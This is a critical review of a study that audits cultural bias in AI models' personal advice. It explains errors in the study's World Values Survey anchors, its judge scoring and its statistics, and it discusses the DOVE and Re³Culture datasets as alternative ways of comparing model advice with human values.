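A judge also had to score autonomy, authority and family, but the prompt explained only the individualism scale. The judge had to guess whether a 5 for authority meant deferring to it or defying it. The paper describes the average family score of 2.77 both as "collectivist" and as a sign that the models play down family obligation, and nobody can say which is right because the ends of the scale weren't defined.

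The design happens to include a check on whether naming the country swayed the judges. Nigeria's "local language" version was in English and didn't mention a country, so it was identical to the American baseline. The judges scored the replies 4.17 when they thought they were for Nigerians and 4.23 when they thought they were for Americans. The small difference suggests that naming the country had little effect, but the check covers only one pair of countries, and the judges may have stronger expectations about India or Japan.

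The gap looks much worse in the same comparison. Replies to Americans and Nigerians had nearly identical scores, but they came out 0.65 points too individualist for Americans and 2.12 for Nigerians. The models had no information showing that these users were Nigerian, yet these replies make up a third of Nigeria's result.

The two judges' scores correlated at 0.575. The average of their scores has a reliability of 2 × 0.575 / (1 + 0.575), or about 0.73, by the formula for averaging measurements. That is respectable for deciding which of two replies is more individualist. But the gap depends on the level of the scores, which a correlation does not measure. If both judges scored every reply 0.76 points too high, the true average gap would be zero.

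One judge seems to have scored higher than the other. Their combined average was 3.81, and DeepSeek-V3's scores averaged about 4.0, so Llama's must have averaged about 3.6. The average gap would therefore be roughly +0.95 using only DeepSeek-V3 and +0.55 using only Llama. Human coders from each country could have shown which figure was more accurate, and Jeripity Venkata recommends using them in future work.

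### The questions behind the anchors

The audit identifies its five survey questions by number. In the World Values Survey's 2017–2021 questionnaire, four of those questions are about different topics from the ones the audit lists.

| Question | Topic in the audit | What the survey asks | Dilemmas that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | How much confidence people have in the government | Leaving a degree the parents chose; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
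| Q75 | Gender roles | How much confidence people have in universities | Giving up a career after marriage |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad | An arranged marriage; an unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women | A job abroad for the eldest child; reporting a relative to the authorities |
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in people's lives | Seeing a therapist against the family's wishes; missing a religious event for work |

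The survey's data files agree with the questionnaire. For example, the World Values Survey (2023) file for China labels Q75 "Confidence: Universities".

The anchors suggest that the audit used the wrong questions, though it may have used the right ones and misprinted their numbers. On the supposed divorce question, Germany scores 2.35, well below South Korea (3.67) and Japan (5.00). That order would be surprising for divorce but is more plausible for respect for authority, which four in five Japanese respondents didn't want more of. On the "authority" question, Mexico has the highest anchor and China the lowest, as one would expect for distrust of the government.

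Eight of the ten dilemmas therefore have anchors on the wrong topic. The audit's largest gap, +1.85, is for the woman whose husband wants her to stop working, and it compares advice about her career with confidence in universities. The audit also reports that models are more deferential at work than local people are, based on a gap of −0.26 between advice about challenging a manager and confidence in the government. Because Mexicans distrust their government, the audit treats Mexico as the country whose people are most willing to contradict a manager.

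Jeripity Venkata tested the choice of questions by having GPT-4o independently match the dilemmas to the five topics. Its matches agreed with the audit's at a kappa of 0.62. But two coders can easily agree that a dilemma about a wife's career belongs under gender roles without either checking the wording of Q75.

The survey has better items for this comparison. Q38 is about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which is very close to the eldest child's dilemma. Q17 is about teaching children obedience, and Q32 is about whether being a housewife is as fulfilling as working for pay.

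### Turning survey answers into a five-point score

According to the audit, it converted each country's average with this formula:

anchor = 1 + 4 × (average − lowest possible answer) / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

A country scores exactly 5.00 only if every respondent gives the most individualist answer, and exactly 1.00 only if all give the most collectivist one. Yet seven of the fifty anchors are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. The paper attributes this to the countries' averages falling at the ends of the answer scale, but the survey results contradict that explanation.

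In Japan, according to the World Values Survey (2023), 25 people said greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), 226 didn't mind (2) and 1,091 said it would be a bad thing (3). The average is 2.79, and the formula gives 1 + 4 × 1.79 / 2, or 4.59. The published anchor is 5.00. Four other anchors don't match the formula either:

| Survey | Question | Published anchor | Anchor by the stated formula |
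|---|---|---|---|
| WVS Japan, 2019 | Respect for authority | 5.00 | 4.59 |
| WVS Nigeria, 2017–18 | Respect for authority | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| WVS Mexico, 2018 | Confidence in government | 5.00 | 4.10 |
| WVS Germany, 2017–18 | Men as business executives | 5.00 | 4.16 |
| WVS United States, 2017 | Men as business executives | 4.65 | 3.99 |

These calculations use unweighted counts, so the official national averages may differ a little, but no weighting could produce a 5.00 if anyone gave a less extreme answer.

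The most likely explanation is that the audit rescaled the averages so that the lowest country in some group got 1 and the highest got 5. On each of the five questions, at least one country scores exactly 1 or 5. If so, an anchor of 5.00 means only that a country had the highest average in the group, and adding a more extreme country would change the other countries' gaps.

In a separate mistake, the paper's worked example uses 2.08, the average of India's five anchors, as India's anchor for the wife's career. This gives a reply scoring 3.9 a gap of +1.82. The table of anchors lists 1.00, which would make the gap +2.90.

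Correcting only the error in Mexico's confidence question would raise its overall gap from +0.17 to +0.44. Japan's negative gap depends heavily on two anchors of 5.00, for respect for authority and the importance of religion. In 2010, the World Values Survey (2021) found a Japanese average of 3.12 out of 4 for religion, which converts to 3.82. If the later figure is similar, correcting both anchors would shrink Japan's gap from −0.43 to about −0.11. The other three Japanese anchors would also need recalculating, so even the sign of the gap is uncertain.

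### Why correct anchors wouldn't be enough

Even if the audit had used suitable questions and converted them correctly, subtracting one score from the other would make sense only if a 4 from a judge and a 4 from a survey represented the same amount of individualism, and neither method ensures this. Judges give a 3 to a "balanced" reply, whereas a 3 on a survey is the middle of the answer scale, and where a country falls on that scale depends on how strongly the question is worded. For example, hardly anyone would agree that women should never work, so almost every country would look individualist on that question.

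China's anchors range from 1.00 for confidence in the government to 4.99 for the importance of religion. A reply with China's average score of 3.65 is 2.65 points too individualist when compared with the first anchor and 1.34 points too collectivist when compared with the second.

An assistant's score can also differ from a national average when most people in the country would agree with its advice. Suppose 70% of people would tell the woman in the shop example to take the job and 30% would tell her to go home. If a judge gives the first answer a 5 and the second a 1, the national average is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.8. An assistant that always recommends the job gets a 5, a gap of +1.2. The gap is real, but it reflects the assistant's uniformity and doesn't mean that local people would find its advice foreign.

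A researcher could build only a very imprecise conversion between the two scales by having the same people answer the survey and write advice, because survey answers predict people's writing poorly. Comparing directions is safer. For example, a researcher could test whether advice becomes more collectivist for countries where surveys find more support for family duty. The audit includes such a test. Across the ten countries, the rank correlation between advice and anchors was between 0.37 and 0.42 for each model, which is not significant with so few countries. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, given the anchors.

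### Results that don't depend on the anchors

Some of the audit's findings hold up because they come from comparing replies with each other, all scored by the same judges. An error in the anchors cancels out in these comparisons, and so does a judge's habit of scoring everything too high.

Gemini's average gap was +0.46, against +0.89 for Claude and +0.92 for GPT-5.4. All three models gave advice for the same dilemmas and countries, so the anchors are identical and the difference arises because Gemini's replies scored about 0.4 points lower. Neither judge graded its own replies, which also makes the comparison more reliable. The judges could still have reacted to a difference in style, such as how often Gemini's replies mention the family.

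The effect of stating a country is probably the best-supported result. It comes from comparing local-language prompts with and without the "I am from" sentence, which keeps the language and the country named to the judges the same. The sentence lowered the average score from 3.94 to 3.74. Scores fell in seven of the nine countries, by as much as 0.53 in Mexico, and rose slightly in Brazil and Germany. Treating each country as one case gives a t of about 2.5, just above the 2.3 needed for significance. Repeating identical prompts made almost no difference to the average. Nigeria's two sets of English prompts with the sentence scored 3.77 and 3.78.

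The effect of language is less certain. When the user stated a country, Claude's replies scored 0.14 lower in the local language than in English, while Gemini's scored 0.14 higher. The judges might score Hindi or Korean differently from English, but that should have shifted both models' scores in the same direction. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude and 0.034 for Gemini, and neither result is quite significant after correcting for testing three models.

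The contrast between topics also remains, but it is weaker. Adding the anchors back to the published gaps gives average scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career and 4.2 for the arranged marriage, but only 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models' advice was therefore more individualist about marriage than about work, at least for these dilemmas. It is unknown whether the advice was more deferential than local people would be.

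Ten dilemmas are too few to support general claims about topics. Replies to the same dilemma resemble each other, and the paper estimates that 27% of the variation in the gap lies between dilemmas. With 84 replies per dilemma, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 83 × 0.27, or 23.4. The 840 replies are therefore equivalent to about 36 independent ones for estimating the average over all the dilemmas people might bring. The same number of replies spread over 84 dilemmas would be equivalent to about 245.

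Ignoring such clustering makes results look more certain than they are, so the paper is wrong to call its simple t-test (t = 15.65) conservative for ignoring it. With clustering accounted for, the equivalent figure for Claude was between 3.86 and 6.81. That is still significant, but significance doesn't make the gap meaningful when its zero point is arbitrary.

### DOVE: comparing text with text

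If advice and survey answers don't share a scale, a researcher can replace the survey with human writing. The most direct comparison is with advice from local people, coded under the same rules as the AI advice. Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) developed a more automated version, DOVE, in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*. They collected about 14,000 texts, such as essays and blogs, from China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. The texts cover 824 topics, including the role of money in people's lives. The models being tested write about the same topics.

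DOVE doesn't start from Hofstede or Schwartz. It builds its own codebook from about 10,000 documents by repeating a few steps:

1. A language model picks out the values expressed in each document and matches them to the current codes.
2. Another model tries to reconstruct the document from those codes alone. If the reconstruction is poor, the codes have missed something.
3. The program splits codes that it uses too often and that reconstruct documents badly, and merges rarely used codes with their nearest neighbours.
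4. It stops when the codebook preserves enough of the content without too much redundancy.

The program then compares the mix of values in human and model texts using optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one mix into another. Moving weight between similar values costs little, and moving it between dissimilar ones costs more. Here is an invented example with three codes:

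| Value | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affection for parents | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Duty to parents | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Own career | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Both models misplace 20 percentage points of weight. Suppose affection and duty are 0.2 apart, while affection and career are 1 apart. Model A's distance from people is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and Model B's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. A simple count of mismatches would have rated the models as equally far off. DOVE uses an "unbalanced" version of the method, which can leave part of a mix unmatched, with a penalty, instead of requiring a match for every value.

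This solves the worst problem in the audit because the same procedure codes both sides, so nobody has to decide what a survey average would look like as an essay. It can also find values that no existing framework includes. Lee and colleagues report that results are reliable with as few as 500 samples per culture.

The drawback is that the results are harder to interpret. A distance measures how much a model differs from people but not in which direction, so a researcher has to inspect the codes to learn whether the model stresses careers, for example, more or less than people do. Codes built from one collection of texts also may not match those built from another. A study using Schwartz's ten values can cite decades of research on what benevolence predicts, but DOVE codes have no such research behind them and might not appear in the next study.

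Coding both sides the same way doesn't remove every bias. Models tend to name values more explicitly than people do, as Wu and Piper found with the morals of stories, so part of the distance may reflect explicit wording. People who publish essays and blogs also don't represent their country as a whole, and they usually aren't advising anyone. To study advice, a researcher would need to replace the essays with texts such as advice columns or forum replies from each country.

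As evidence of validity, Lee and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.32 between DOVE's results and performance on other tasks, across experiments with 12 models. They found a weaker correlation for existing benchmarks, but 0.32 still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in that performance.

### Re³Culture: surveys and answers from the same people

*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) combines established questionnaires with written answers from the same people. Its dataset, Re³Culture, has more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, with over 150 from each. Participants completed a 21-item PVQ and Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire. They then chose realistic questions on topics such as family and work, ranked the values that mattered for each one, and wrote a response, covering more than 6,000 questions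 in total.

For all of this, participants gave both their own view and what they believed their community expects. The distinction matters for any comparison with "people in this country". A Korean woman may think that daughters should be free to leave the family shop and also believe that most Koreans disagree with her. If many others privately share her view, an assistant that follows perceived expectations will give advice that few people favour.

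Yao and colleagues found that when models were asked to play members of a culture, their answers were usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves. This is better evidence for the stereotype explanation than the audit's result for Japan, because it compares the models with two sets of answers from the same people. The models also matched adults under 45 better than older adults.

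Questionnaire scores in the dataset also barely predicted people's priorities in specific situations. Yao and colleagues used each participant's PVQ profile to predict which of two values that person would rank higher for a particular question, and were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the errors may come from the language model that translated participants' chosen values into Schwartz's ten. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice (0.201 against 0.153), while self-direction was far ahead in questions about personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115). A national average for self-direction would therefore be a poor standard for judging advice about a job offer.

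Re³Culture keeps more of the link to earlier research than DOVE does, because its participants have ordinary PVQ and Hofstede scores. It also records participants' reasons. For example, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean cared about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. Coding only the recommendation would miss this difference.

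Yao and colleagues used much smaller samples than national surveys do, and they don't claim that these represent whole populations. All four communities are Asian, so the data can't show whether an assistant leans towards American or European values. The researchers first kept questions on which models gave different answers for different cultures, and participants then chose ones they considered culturally distinctive. This selection helps find differences, but it probably makes the cultures look further apart than ordinary requests for advice would.

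A researcher could combine the strengths of both approaches by asking an assistant Re³Culture's questions and having human coders label its replies and the participants' personal answers together, without knowing which are which. Using Schwartz's values as the codebook, the coders might find that the assistant supports self-direction in 50% of its replies and Korean participants support it in 35% of theirs. These figures could be compared directly because both would be percentages of written answers to the same questions.

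### A national average and a single user

Even a sound comparison doesn't show that the advice is wrong for the person who asked, because people within a country differ too much. In Re³Culture, the average difference in Schwartz's values between demographic groups within a culture was 0.306, not far below the 0.354 between cultures. Advice based on Nigeria's average values would repeat the ecological fallacy by assuming that a Nigerian user holds them.

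Users also reveal what they want. The wife in the audit writes, "I do not want to give up my career." The student who hates the degree feels suffocated every day and has worked seriously on something else for years. Advice that takes these statements into account will look individualist in any country, and advice closer to the national average would sometimes support the relatives the user is struggling with.

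Other dilemmas involve considerations that aren't cultural preferences. In one, a user has had severe anxiety for almost a year and a doctor has recommended therapy, but the family objects. The audit compares the advice with how important religion is in the user's country, so recommending treatment produces a much larger gap for a Nigerian user than for a Japanese user, although the medical reasons for it are the same.

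Jeripity Venkata accepts that the audit measures how models behave, not what users in these countries want. Finding out what users want would require asking them, for example by showing them several replies to their own question and recording which one they find most useful and why. The reasons are essential because users can prefer a reply for something other than its values. When Yao and colleagues examined feedback on conversations about values and controversial subjects in an existing dataset, only 11.4% of the explanations for preferring a reply mentioned agreement with its values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.
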